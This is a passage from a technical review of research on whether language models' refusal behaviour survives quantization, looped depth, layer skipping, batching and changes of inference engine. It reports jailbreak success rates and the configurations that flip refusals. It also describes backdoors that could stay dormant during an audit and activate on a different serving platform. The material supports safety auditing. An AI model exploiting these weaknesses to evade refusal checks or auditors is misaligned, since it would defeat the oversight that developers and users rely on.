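Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The weights of dense models aren't necessarily as readable as those of sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method found understandable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the most influential nonzero weights in sparse models, but for only 0–3% in dense ones.

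#### Modelling only what fine-tuning changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, applied the same kind of training to an easier problem. They modelled only how fine-tuning had changed a model's MLPs, rather than replacing the MLPs completely. Their main example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. Each layer of the surrogate combines the fine-tuned model's attention, the MLP from before fine-tuning, and a small transcoder, called an adapter, that supplies the difference.

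Hu and colleagues trained the adapters to match the fine-tuned model's outputs and internal activations, and added a bridging loss. To compute this loss, they passed each layer's activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and measured the KL divergence of the resulting output from the fine-tuned model's own output. They then compared top tokens on text that the fine-tuned model had written.

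| Compared with the fine-tuned model | Positions with a different top token |
|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with its old MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the adapter that had the fewest active features | 13.6% |
| The same, with the adapter that had the most | 9.2% |
| The same, with its MLPs retrained to imitate the fine-tuned model | 8.5% |

The best adapter came close to the last row, which Hu and colleagues use to estimate the best result achievable with their training data. Errors did not seem to build up as they did for Ameisen and colleagues. The fewer layers of the fine-tuned model Hu and colleagues replaced, the closer the output was to the original's, so later layers did not seem to be masking errors from earlier ones.

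The effect of an intervention also transferred from the surrogate to the fine-tuned model. About 2.5% of the adapter's features were responsible for words such as "wait" that the model uses to interrupt its own reasoning. Removing these features from the surrogate shortened its replies by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the fine-tuned model also shortened its replies, but slightly reduced accuracy.

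For a safety audit, this approach would be most useful if the behaviour came from fine-tuning, as refusal usually does. It would be less useful for a backdoor that predates fine-tuning, because the surrogate would still run the old MLPs that contain the backdoor, but the adapter's features describe only what fine-tuning changed.

#### Why the agreement figures are hard to compare

The adapter surrogate's top token differs at 9.2% of positions, so it agrees at 90.8%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported, because most of the surrogate consists of original parts and its test included many easy tokens, which the other test excluded. Even the model before fine-tuning, with no adapter, agreed at 60.8% of positions.

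Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report an even higher figure, a top-1 agreement of 98.7% with a replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B. They used it to study how a language model performs three memory tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether to update stored facts, and later using them to answer questions. For each task, they identified the ten features that appeared most often in the traced circuits and compared the effect of removing them with the effect of removing random features from the same layers.

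For decisions about updating, removing the ten features changed the probability of the model's chosen token by about 0.26 more than removing random ones. Mao and colleagues found no detectable difference for extracting facts or answering questions, which they take as a sign that such a small model has no concentrated circuit for those tasks. In larger models, they found clear effects for all three tasks. A replacement model that almost always predicts the same token as the original model can still yield circuits whose main features have no measurably greater effect than random ones, so researchers have to test each circuit separately.

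None of these experiments measured how often a surrogate and its original differ on whether to refuse. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving refusal or deception, which would take much less computation than covering everything a model can do. But the narrower the training text, the more attacks would be out of distribution for the surrogate, and Friedman and colleagues found that a surrogate that otherwise closely matches its original can diverge from it on such inputs.

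## Safety tests with fixed weights and a changed computation

Researchers have counted the refusals that flip under three changes that operators make to save memory or time: rounding the KV cache, running a looped model with fewer or more loops, and letting individual tokens skip layers. The first two leave the trained weights unchanged, and the third also keeps them but adds small trained components. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether refusal transfers from one forward pass to another.

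### Rounding the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues tested eleven instruction-tuned models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks with 1,894 prompts in total. They kept the weights in 16-bit precision and rounded only the keys and values, just before the attention step used them. Rounding to b bits gives each number 2^b evenly spaced levels, so 4 bits allow 16 levels and 2 bits allow four. Their main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of originally refused prompts that the model complies with after the rounding.

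A trained classifier, WildGuard, judged the replies. On a blinded sample of 200, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

The table gives ConditionalFlip for five of the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The figures in brackets compare perplexity on encyclopedia text with its value at 16 bits.

| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% (6,900×) | 80.6% (10,700×) | 80.2% (8,100×) |
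| Mistral-7B | 15.2% (1.03×) | 17.1% (1.35×) | 80.2% (27×) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% (1.09×) | 51.6% (9.1×) | 85.5% (13,800×) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% (1.12×) | 1.7% (4.8×) | 58.1% (254×) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% (1.02×) | 0.8% (1.5×) | 91.8% (335×) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit-width is safe for all models. Qwen2.5-7B already breaks down at 6 bits. Gemma 2 keeps nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but loses 91.8% of them at 2, so a finding that it is safe at 3 bits does not carry over to 2.

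Many of the largest losses come from models that have stopped working. A model whose perplexity is thousands of times higher than normal can no longer predict ordinary text, and an operator would notice this. WildGuard also scored Qwen2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache as refusing 97.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The model had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than becoming willing to help with both.

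Mistral-7B is the more worrying case because 50 of its 328 refusals turned into compliance with the 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Its overall refusal rate hardly moved, from 63.1% to 61.9%, so about 44 requests that it had answered at 16 bits must have become refusals. About 18% of its 520 decisions therefore flipped. The overall refusal rate carries over to the 4-bit cache almost exactly, but the decision on a particular request often doesn't.

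Flips in both directions suggest that rounding changed decisions that were already close. Mistral probably makes many close decisions, since it refuses only 63% of AdvBench requests at full precision, compared with 99% for Gemma, and even an 8-bit cache flipped 2.7% of its refusals. The size of the effect also depends on the prompts. The 4-bit cache flipped 20.2% of Mistral's refusals on another benchmark, HarmBench, but only 4.1% on the harmful prompts that accompany XSTest.

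All 465 of Qwen's flipped replies at 4 bits diverged from the original at the first token. For Mistral's 50 flipped replies, the median divergence was at the sixth token and the latest at the 31st. This supports the idea that refusals are most sensitive to changes in the opening words.

#### When more damage looks safer

Most of the harm comes from rounding the keys. At 4 bits, rounding only Qwen's keys flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values flipped 0.6%. But in Llama 3.1 at 3 bits, rounding the keys alone caused 18 flips, and rounding both keys and values caused 8.

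Xu and colleagues examined the 16 prompts on which only the keys-only version had flipped. That version's replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. With the values rounded as well, replies averaged 76 characters and were much less coherent, and WildGuard classified them as refusals. The extra rounding made the model look safer by damaging its writing. Flip rates for badly degraded models can therefore be too low as well as too high, so refusal counts should be paired with a check that the model can still write coherently.

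#### A setting that operators use

The tests above simulate rounding. To check a real server, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on 100 AdvBench prompts. The model refused 99 of them with a 16-bit cache. With an 8-bit cache in the FP8 e5m2 format, 30 of those 99 refusals (30.3%) flipped to compliance. A second FP8 format, e4m3, flipped seven (7.1%). Simulated rounding to 256 evenly spaced levels had flipped only 0.2% on the full benchmark.

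The formats all use 8 bits but allocate them differently. FP8 e5m2 uses five bits for a number's scale and only two for its digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent just 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so rounding can change a value by up to 11%. The e4m3 format has one more bit for the digits, which roughly halves the error. A finding that a model is "safe with an 8-bit cache" is therefore too vague unless it names the format. However, the server test covered only one model, the most fragile of the eleven.

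Other serving conditions mattered less. Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling changed the flip rates of four models by less than five points, and adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler before the request did not make the losses systematically worse.

### Why refusal can fail before perplexity rises

Xu and colleagues explain Mistral's result with an argument about signal and noise. Let h be a vector of d numbers inside the model, and suppose that rounding adds random noise with variance σ² in every direction. The total noise is then dσ² on average, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the whole vector is

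SNR_full = |h|² / (dσ²).

Now suppose that refusal depends on only r of the d directions, which form the "safety subspace", and let h_S be the part of h that lies in it. The noise in that subspace is rσ², so

SNR_S = |h_S|² / (rσ²).

Dividing the second ratio by the first removes σ² and gives

SNR_S = α × SNR_full, where α = (|h_S|²/r) / (|h|²/d).

The factor α is the average signal per direction in the safety subspace divided by the average over the whole vector. Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries, a squared length of 1,000 and a noise variance of 0.01 per entry. Its overall SNR is 100. If refusal depends on one direction whose squared signal is 0.01, then α is 0.01 and the SNR for refusal is 1. The rounding noise is then as large as the refusal signal, even though the total noise is only 1% of the vector's squared length.

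The algebra is correct, but it explains the observations only if α is small, and a low number of directions does not guarantee that. For example, if the single refusal direction had a squared signal of 4, α would be 4, and rounding would disturb refusal less than it disturbs the average direction. Xu and colleagues did not measure α, but suggest values between 0.001 and 0.01 because these would account for the gap between perplexity and refusal.

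In each model's most sensitive layer, the measured rounding error along the refusal direction was 7.50 for Qwen and 0.91 for Mistral, a ratio of 8.2. But Qwen's total rounding error was about 4.5 times as large as Mistral's, so the error's direction accounts for only a factor of about 1.8. The measurement connects cache rounding to the refusal direction, but it does not show that the refusal signal is unusually weak.

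#### Sudden losses

A related argument addresses the jump between 3 and 2 bits. Suppose the model refuses when a score is above zero, a request has a score of m, and rounding adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation s to that score. The chance that the refusal flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Going from 3 bits to 2 widens the rounding step from 1/7 to 1/3 of the range, so s grows by a factor of 2.33. A request with m = 3s at 3 bits has a 0.1% chance of flipping. At 2 bits, its chance is about 10%. If most of a model's refusals have similar margins, they all become vulnerable at about the same bit-width.

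However, the noise model can't produce a flip rate above 50%. Noise centred on zero is as likely to push the score towards refusal as away from it, so a request that starts on the refusing side flips less than half the time. Gemma's 91.8% must have another cause. Coarse rounding may shift the score in one direction, or Gemma may break down, as its perplexity suggests. The noise model fits Mistral's flips in both directions much better than the near-total losses.

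### Diagnosing the damage

Xu and colleagues also developed a way to choose a remedy. It relies on a few channels (entries of the key and value vectors) having much larger ranges than the others. If a whole layer shares one rounding scale, these outliers determine the rounding step for every channel.

Suppose the largest channel has a range of 30 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 1. A shared 4-bit scale has 15 steps of size 2, so rounding can erase all variation in the smaller channel. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of about 0.07.

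The diagnostic, called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), rounds the most sensitive layer to 3 bits, first with one shared scale and then with a separate scale for each channel:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale).

The first layer of Qwen2.5-7B is the most sensitive. Rounding that layer alone flipped 33 of 48 refusals with a shared scale and 15 with separate scales, so PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%.

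Xu and colleagues prove a matching formula for rounding error. The average squared error is proportional to the square of the step, so using separate scales removes a share 1 − (R_c/R)² of that error. Here R_c is the range of the refusal channel and R is the largest range in the layer. In the example above, the share is 99.9%. If the refusal channel had a range of 27, close to the outlier's 30, the share would be only 19%. The proof concerns rounding error, and applying it to flips requires the extra assumption that flips fall along with the error.

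PCR and the number of sensitive layers together define three failure modes.

| Failure mode | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers crush the channels that refusal uses | Separate scales prevent most flips | One scale for every 64 channels |
| Refusal uses the outlier channels themselves | Separate scales help little | Keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits |
| Damage builds up over many layers | Many layers each flip over 10% of refusals when rounded alone | Combine both remedies or use more bits |

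The prescribed remedies reduced flips in all nine of the main models. Using one scale per 64 channels cut Gemma's rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache only 7% larger. Mistral's rate fell from 15.2% to 7.3%. Phi-3.5-mini's rate at 3 bits fell from 43.8% to 6.9%, but this required keeping 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which made the cache 47% larger. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

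The remedies have better support than the classification. Xu and colleagues set the threshold for a low PCR at 30%, but none of the eleven models scored below 50%, so there is no clear example of refusal that relies on outlier channels. Gemma's score of 100% is based on about three flips. PCR is also a poor predictor of how much a remedy will help. DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5%, but an established method that gives each key channel its own scale removed only 22% of its flips at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues accept that PCR predicts the direction of an improvement more reliably than its size. An operator would still have to rerun the harmful prompts with the remedy in place.

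### Running more or fewer loops

Rounding makes the computation less precise but keeps every step. In looped models such as Ouro, an operator can also change the number of steps, because Ouro can produce an answer after any of its four loops. *SAFE AT ONE LOOP, RISKY AT ANOTHER* by Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measures safety after each of the four loops in models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters.

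The researchers used harmful requests from four benchmarks, both unmodified and as adversarial prompts produced by three automated attack methods. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies from the original models, averaged over benchmarks and attacks.

| Model and prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
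| 1.4B, adversarial | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| 2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| 2.6B, adversarial | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

On plain requests, both models gave fewer harmful replies at four loops than at one, though the decline was not steady. On adversarial prompts, both were much less safe at three or four loops than at one. Someone who tested only plain requests would therefore miss the loss of safety on the inputs that attackers use.

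Wang and colleagues do not establish why the trend reverses. A model with more loops may be better at following instructions, including those in an adversarial prompt. Alternatively, replies after one loop may often be too poor to count as harmful help. The paper reports general ability only at four loops, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Attacks that work at one depth often work at another. For the larger model, adversarial prompts succeeded 73% of the time at the depth they were built for and 63% at the other depths. For the smaller one, the figures were 62% and 47%. An attack that an auditor finds on a shallower version of a model is therefore well worth trying on the deployed version. A failed attack is weaker evidence about other depths, because the same prompt can fail at some and succeed at others. One of the paper's examples failed at one and three loops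 but succeeded at two and four.

#### Why training every depth did not help

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models safer at all depths. They first fine-tuned each model on examples of safe behaviour and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Standard DPO trained only the output after four loops, while their variant, LoopDPO, averaged the same objective over all four depths.

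LoopDPO was no better than DPO. Averaged over all attacks and depths, 21.9% of adversarial prompts succeeded against the smaller model after LoopDPO and 21.1% after DPO. For the larger model, the figures were 45.2% and 44.9%.

The training data may be part of the reason. Both replies were unsafe in 32,656 of the 73,907 pairs (44%). DPO rewards only the difference between the two replies, so training can meet the objective by making one unsafe reply more likely, and averaging over depths repeats this at every loop. The depths also share their weights, so an update that helps at one depth can hurt at another.

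Wang and colleagues' own method, SafeBridge, changes both the objective and the network. Each training reply has a label η, which is 1 if the reply is safe and −1 if it is unsafe. If r is the change in the reply's log-probability since the start of this training, the method computes a safety score

q = ηβr,

where β is a constant, and penalizes low values of q. The score rises when a safe reply becomes more likely or an unsafe one less likely, whatever happens to the other reply in the pair. Further terms put extra weight on the depth with the largest loss and discourage q from falling between one loop and the next.

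SafeBridge also gives the second, third and fourth loops their own small adjustments, which rescale and shift each layer's output. A "bridge" adds a weighted copy of the state after two loops to later loops. Together these additions make up about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Training also updates the original weights, so comparing SafeBridge with DPO means comparing models with different weights. Within each trained model, however, the weights are the same at every depth.

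| Smaller model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial success after DPO | 19.2% | 2.7% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Adversarial success after LoopDPO | 19.8% | 3.2% | 26.0% | 38.6% |
| Adversarial success after SafeBridge | 12.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Harmless prompts refused after DPO | 3.6% | 63.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused after SafeBridge | 5.6% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 6.0% |

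SafeBridge lowered overall attack success from 50.4% before any safety training to 4.6% for the smaller model, and from 65.7% to 9.9% for the larger one. Wang and colleagues also tested the smaller model on one benchmark with parts of the method removed. Removing the penalty on individual replies had the largest effect, raising average attack success from 4.4% to 20.8%. Removing the adjustments for each depth raised it to 15.4%, and removing the bridge raised it to 7.7%.

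The last two rows of the table show why attack success is not enough on its own. At two loops, the DPO model looks very safe, but it refuses 63.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7.6% at the same depth before the safety training. SafeBridge has nearly the same problem at two loops, but at four loops it has low attack success and few false refusals.

Some of SafeBridge's advantage at four loops may come from no longer writing harmful plans before refusing. The first round of fine-tuning used data that teaches a model to summarize its intended answer, check the summary for safety and only then reply. In one printed example, the DPO model writes a harmful plan after four loops, then refuses because the plan breaks its rules, and the classifier counts the reply as a successful attack. SafeBridge refuses in the same example without writing a plan. A leaked plan can still be harmful, but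 it is a different failure from full compliance. The paper does not report how common such plans were.

An attacker who can choose among prompts succeeds more often than the averages indicate. Wang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of four prompts succeeded, each built against a different depth. By that measure, each of the three attack methods still broke about a quarter of the requests to the larger SafeBridge model.

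### Skipping layers token by token

Ordinary transformers can also run with fewer layers, but recent ones can skip very few without losing much accuracy. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each layer's predictions resemble the final layer's, and found that in most newer models the two become similar only near the end. They then let models stop early once the resemblance was high enough, which they judged using the final output, information a real server would not have at that point. With an accuracy loss of at most about five points on a general-knowledge test, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, but Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.2%. Wei and colleagues ran no safety tests, but their results suggest that an operator who wants to save a lot of computation has to add something to the model.

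In token-level skipping, a small trained network called a router decides, for each token and layer, whether to run the layer or bypass it, and a small adapter can replace a bypassed layer. *SAFEDEPTH* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two existing systems of this kind, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, on Llama 3 8B, and then introduced one designed for safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply and, in the last row, the share of harmless prompts that each system refused.

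| Test | All layers | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain | 3.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
| JailbreakBench, adversarial | 4.5% | 41.0% | 34.5% | 21.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

As with the looped models, the difference was much larger on adversarial requests than on plain ones. FlexiDepth's unsafe rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the full model's on plain HarmBench requests and 46 points higher on adversarial ones. Its general ability suffered much less. It scored 65.7% on a test of school-level maths problems, compared with 70.4% for the full model.

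Li and Harris investigated the cause by restoring skipped layers. Restoring them while the model read the prompt reduced unsafe replies more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer. Restoring one layer at a time made replies safer for some layers and less safe for others, so running more of the network is not always safer. They also found that harmful intent could already be detected in intermediate layers even when a single later layer determined whether the reply was safe. A monitor that uses those intermediate layers might therefore keep working after skipping has weakened refusal, though they did not test one.

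#### Training the router for safety

SafeDepth freezes the original weights and trains only the router and adapters. The adapters first learn to imitate the layers they replace. The router then learns to skip layers while preserving the model's ordinary predictions. In the last stage, Li and Harris take requests that still receive unsafe replies and reverse the router's decisions at one layer, running it where it had been skipped or skipping it where it had been run. They generate the whole reply again, and if it is now safe, they narrow the change down to individual tokens. They then train the router on the changes that worked, and on harmless requests to guard against new refusals.

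SafeDepth is safer than the earlier systems on most tests but much less safe than the full model. On adversarial HarmBench prompts, its unsafe rate is nearly three times the full model's. On WildJailbreak, it beats DiffSkip by about one percentage point. The percentages suggest that the test had 96 requests, which would make this a difference of one request. Li and Harris report that the last training stage reduced unsafe replies on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2%, but these percentages cannot both come from 96 requests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

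Skipping layers did not always save computation. SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model on the maths problems but 35% more on WildJailbreak, because its replies there were about twice as long. Refusals are short, so refusing less often makes the average reply longer.

These results are slightly less direct than the cache and loop experiments because skipping systems add trained parts, and that training may itself affect refusal. But the parts are hard to leave out. SafeDepth's maths score fell from 66.6% to 4.0% without its adapters. ShortGPT, which simply removes eight of Llama's 32 layers, gave unsafe replies to 70.4% of plain HarmBench requests, but it also refused 76.8% of harmless XSTest prompts and solved only 2% of the maths problems.

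### From rounding and skipping to removed nonlinearities

All these experiments use lower precision or fewer layers, but they keep the activation functions in every layer they run. None of them tests the auditor's surrogate, which runs every layer at full precision without Swish.

Deleting Swish also produces a different kind of error from rounding. With evenly spaced levels, rounding moves a number within the range by at most half a step, and an operator can shrink the step by adding bits. The error from deleting Swish is a fixed function of the input, and no setting reduces it. The noise argument for refusal relies on errors averaging to zero, so it does not cover this case.

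The size of a change to the computation is a poor guide to how many refusals it will flip. Rounding a cache can flip refusals, but that doesn't mean a larger change, such as deleting Swish, will flip more. Llama 3.1 lost 1.7% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache that nearly quintupled its perplexity, while Mistral lost 15.2% when its perplexity rose by 3%.

A direct test of refusal would run the same harmful and harmless prompts through a model with and without Swish, using the same weights. The comparison would be informative only if the model could still write coherent replies without Swish. It would also not answer the auditor's original question, because none of these experiments planted a backdoor and checked whether its trigger still worked after the computation changed.

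## What served models show

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, so Anthropic didn't see where drift could occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). Later observations of served models, including Claude, show that the forward pass can still depend on how busy the server is, which chip it uses and which software it runs.

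### Why identical requests get different replies

The same request often gets different replies even at a temperature of zero, where decoding is greedy and the reply should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this mainly to the number of requests that a server processes together.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

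For a given batch size, the routines in a typical forward pass add numbers in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, contrary to the common assumption that the order varies because a chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times. Each core can compute a whole sum on its own when the batch has many requests, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. A user's reply therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between their requests.

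The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Those eight replies account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the variety came from later near-ties.

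All the replies became identical when Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. These routines slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Hardware can also affect a model's outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied considerably in bfloat16 and less in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits. They were much more consistent in 32-bit arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier tests at temperature zero in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

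### Refusals across batch sizes

Batching can also flip refusals, but it seems to do so rarely. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent small models the same prompts individually and in batches of up to 32, with greedy decoding. Kadadekar also used knowledge and reasoning questions as a control to see whether batching affected refusals more than other answers.

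In the first three models, an automated scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the control results. Kadadekar then read 63 apparent flips and judged only 17 real. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as compliance. This correction, which depends on one reader's judgement, lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%. That is far below the 30% of refusals that Xu and colleagues saw flip with one FP8 cache format.

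A larger comparison of 15 models found that safety results changed about as often as control results, at rates from zero to 2.39% across models. These figures come from automated scoring, so the true rates may be much lower, as they were for the first three models. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also tended to have more changes in safety results, with a correlation of 0.91. An operator could look for fragile models by comparing output texts, without judging which outputs are refusals.

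The flips had no consistent direction. Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. But in another experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips went towards compliance. That experiment found no overall effect, though it could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

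The cause of the flips is clearer than their direction. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the score had changed. Using the usual routines, 22 flipped again, but with batch-invariant routines none flipped and none of the text changed. The test covered one serving program and one type of GPU, but it suggests operators can remove this source of flips if they accept slower replies.

### The same weights in different serving software

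An inference engine is the program that loads the weights and generates text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five popular engines and in a standard reference program. They kept the weights, GPU and 16-bit precision the same, used greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time to exclude batching effects.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.2% to 78.5% of a set of 1,319 school maths problems in four of the six programs, but 73.5% in LMDeploy and only 61.9% in Ollama. Near-ties could easily explain the small differences among the first four, but not Ollama's result. Ollama's answers differed from the reference program's on about 361 problems. If both programs drew their answers from the same distribution, changes from right to wrong would be as likely as changes from wrong to right. The net change would then typically be within about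 19 problems, the square root of 361, but Ollama had a net loss of about 219.

Pape and colleagues traced such differences mainly to numerical drift from optimizations such as special GPU routines, and to engines' different default settings for adjusting the logits before choosing a token. These defaults can have a large effect even when no tokens are nearly tied, but an operator can correct them once someone notices.

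The engine also affected safety results. The success rate of adversarial prompts against the same DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. This model also had the largest spread in maths scores, so other models may vary less. Still, an auditor can't assume that a jailbreak rate measured in one engine holds in another.

Backdoors may not transfer between engines either. Pape and colleagues cite security research in which attackers used numerical differences between platforms to activate backdoors. A backdoor could therefore stay dormant on an auditor's machine and work on the deployed server. Few of the 35,000 machine-learning papers that Pape and colleagues surveyed name the software used to run the models, so readers often can't check for such differences.

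### Two engines in one training run

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often use a fast engine to generate replies and a different one to calculate the replies' probabilities and update the weights. Both engines assign a probability to the same tokens, so developers can directly measure how much those probabilities differ.

*Relax* (2026), which describes one such training system, reports a difference of 0.0122 in log-probability for Qwen3-4B in bfloat16, or about 1.2% in a token's probability. The gap fell to 0.0016 in FP16, a 7.7-fold reduction. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to bfloat16's low precision and notes that FP16 is eight times as precise. The gap shrank by nearly the same factor, which suggests that rounding caused most of the gap in this case.

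Because of the mismatch, a developer updates one computation using replies from a slightly different one. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, performance collapsed partway through training when the method ignored this difference, and the KL divergence between the engines spiked at around the same time. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the mismatch, with a KL divergence of about 0.001, and also when they made the two engines' results identical and used no correction. The mismatch therefore probably caused the collapse, although the researchers compared only one run of each kind.

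A small mismatch doesn't always do lasting damage. In *Relax*, the model improved faster at first with FP16, but both formats reached similar final rewards. These experiments did not measure refusals, so they don't show whether safety training loses some of its effect when a different engine handles users' requests.

### Faults on a provider's servers

Some changes on real servers are much larger than rounding differences. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has "strict equivalence standards" for them.

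A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% during the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected more than others. Separately, a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some users received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English replies.

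The remaining fault involved number precision and a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Claude's token probabilities used a 16-bit format, but the compiler ran some steps in 32 bits. Different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Removing it in August exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic switched to an exact method and used 32-bit precision for more of the steps, which slightly reduced efficiency.

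A large gap between the top two tokens does not protect against this kind of fault. The margin condition assumes that logits change only slightly, but removing a token from the list has the same effect as setting its logit to negative infinity.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company opened a public investigation about a month after the routing error began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It published no refusal rates for the affected requests, so it is unclear whether the faults made Claude less safe.

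Even a serious safety failure could be hard to see in an overall average. Suppose a fault doubled harmful compliance from 2% to 4%, but only on the 0.8% of requests that went to the wrong servers. The overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.016%. To notice the fault, the operator would need separate figures for each group of servers. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

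### Telling a shift from ordinary variation

With ordinary variation, individual replies differ but the chance of each kind of reply stays the same, whereas a shift changes those chances. Suppose one server refuses a borderline request 190 times out of 200 and another refuses it 186 times. Chance could easily explain that difference, but if the second server refused only 160 times, that would be strong evidence of a shift. Ordinary variation can still matter for safety. The first server complied ten times, and an auditor who sent the request only once would probably have recorded a refusal and missed this.

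An operator can investigate further by logging the engine version, chip, number format and batch size for each request. If replaying a request gives different replies only when the batch size changes, rounding is the likely cause. If one group of servers has a lower refusal rate at every batch size, the operator should check that group for a fault or a different configuration.

Outsiders can usually see only a served model's replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a statistical test that works from these replies alone. The auditor sends the same prompts to a commercial endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) and to a reference copy of the released weights, then tests whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution. By this method, 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models in 2024 differed from the reference.

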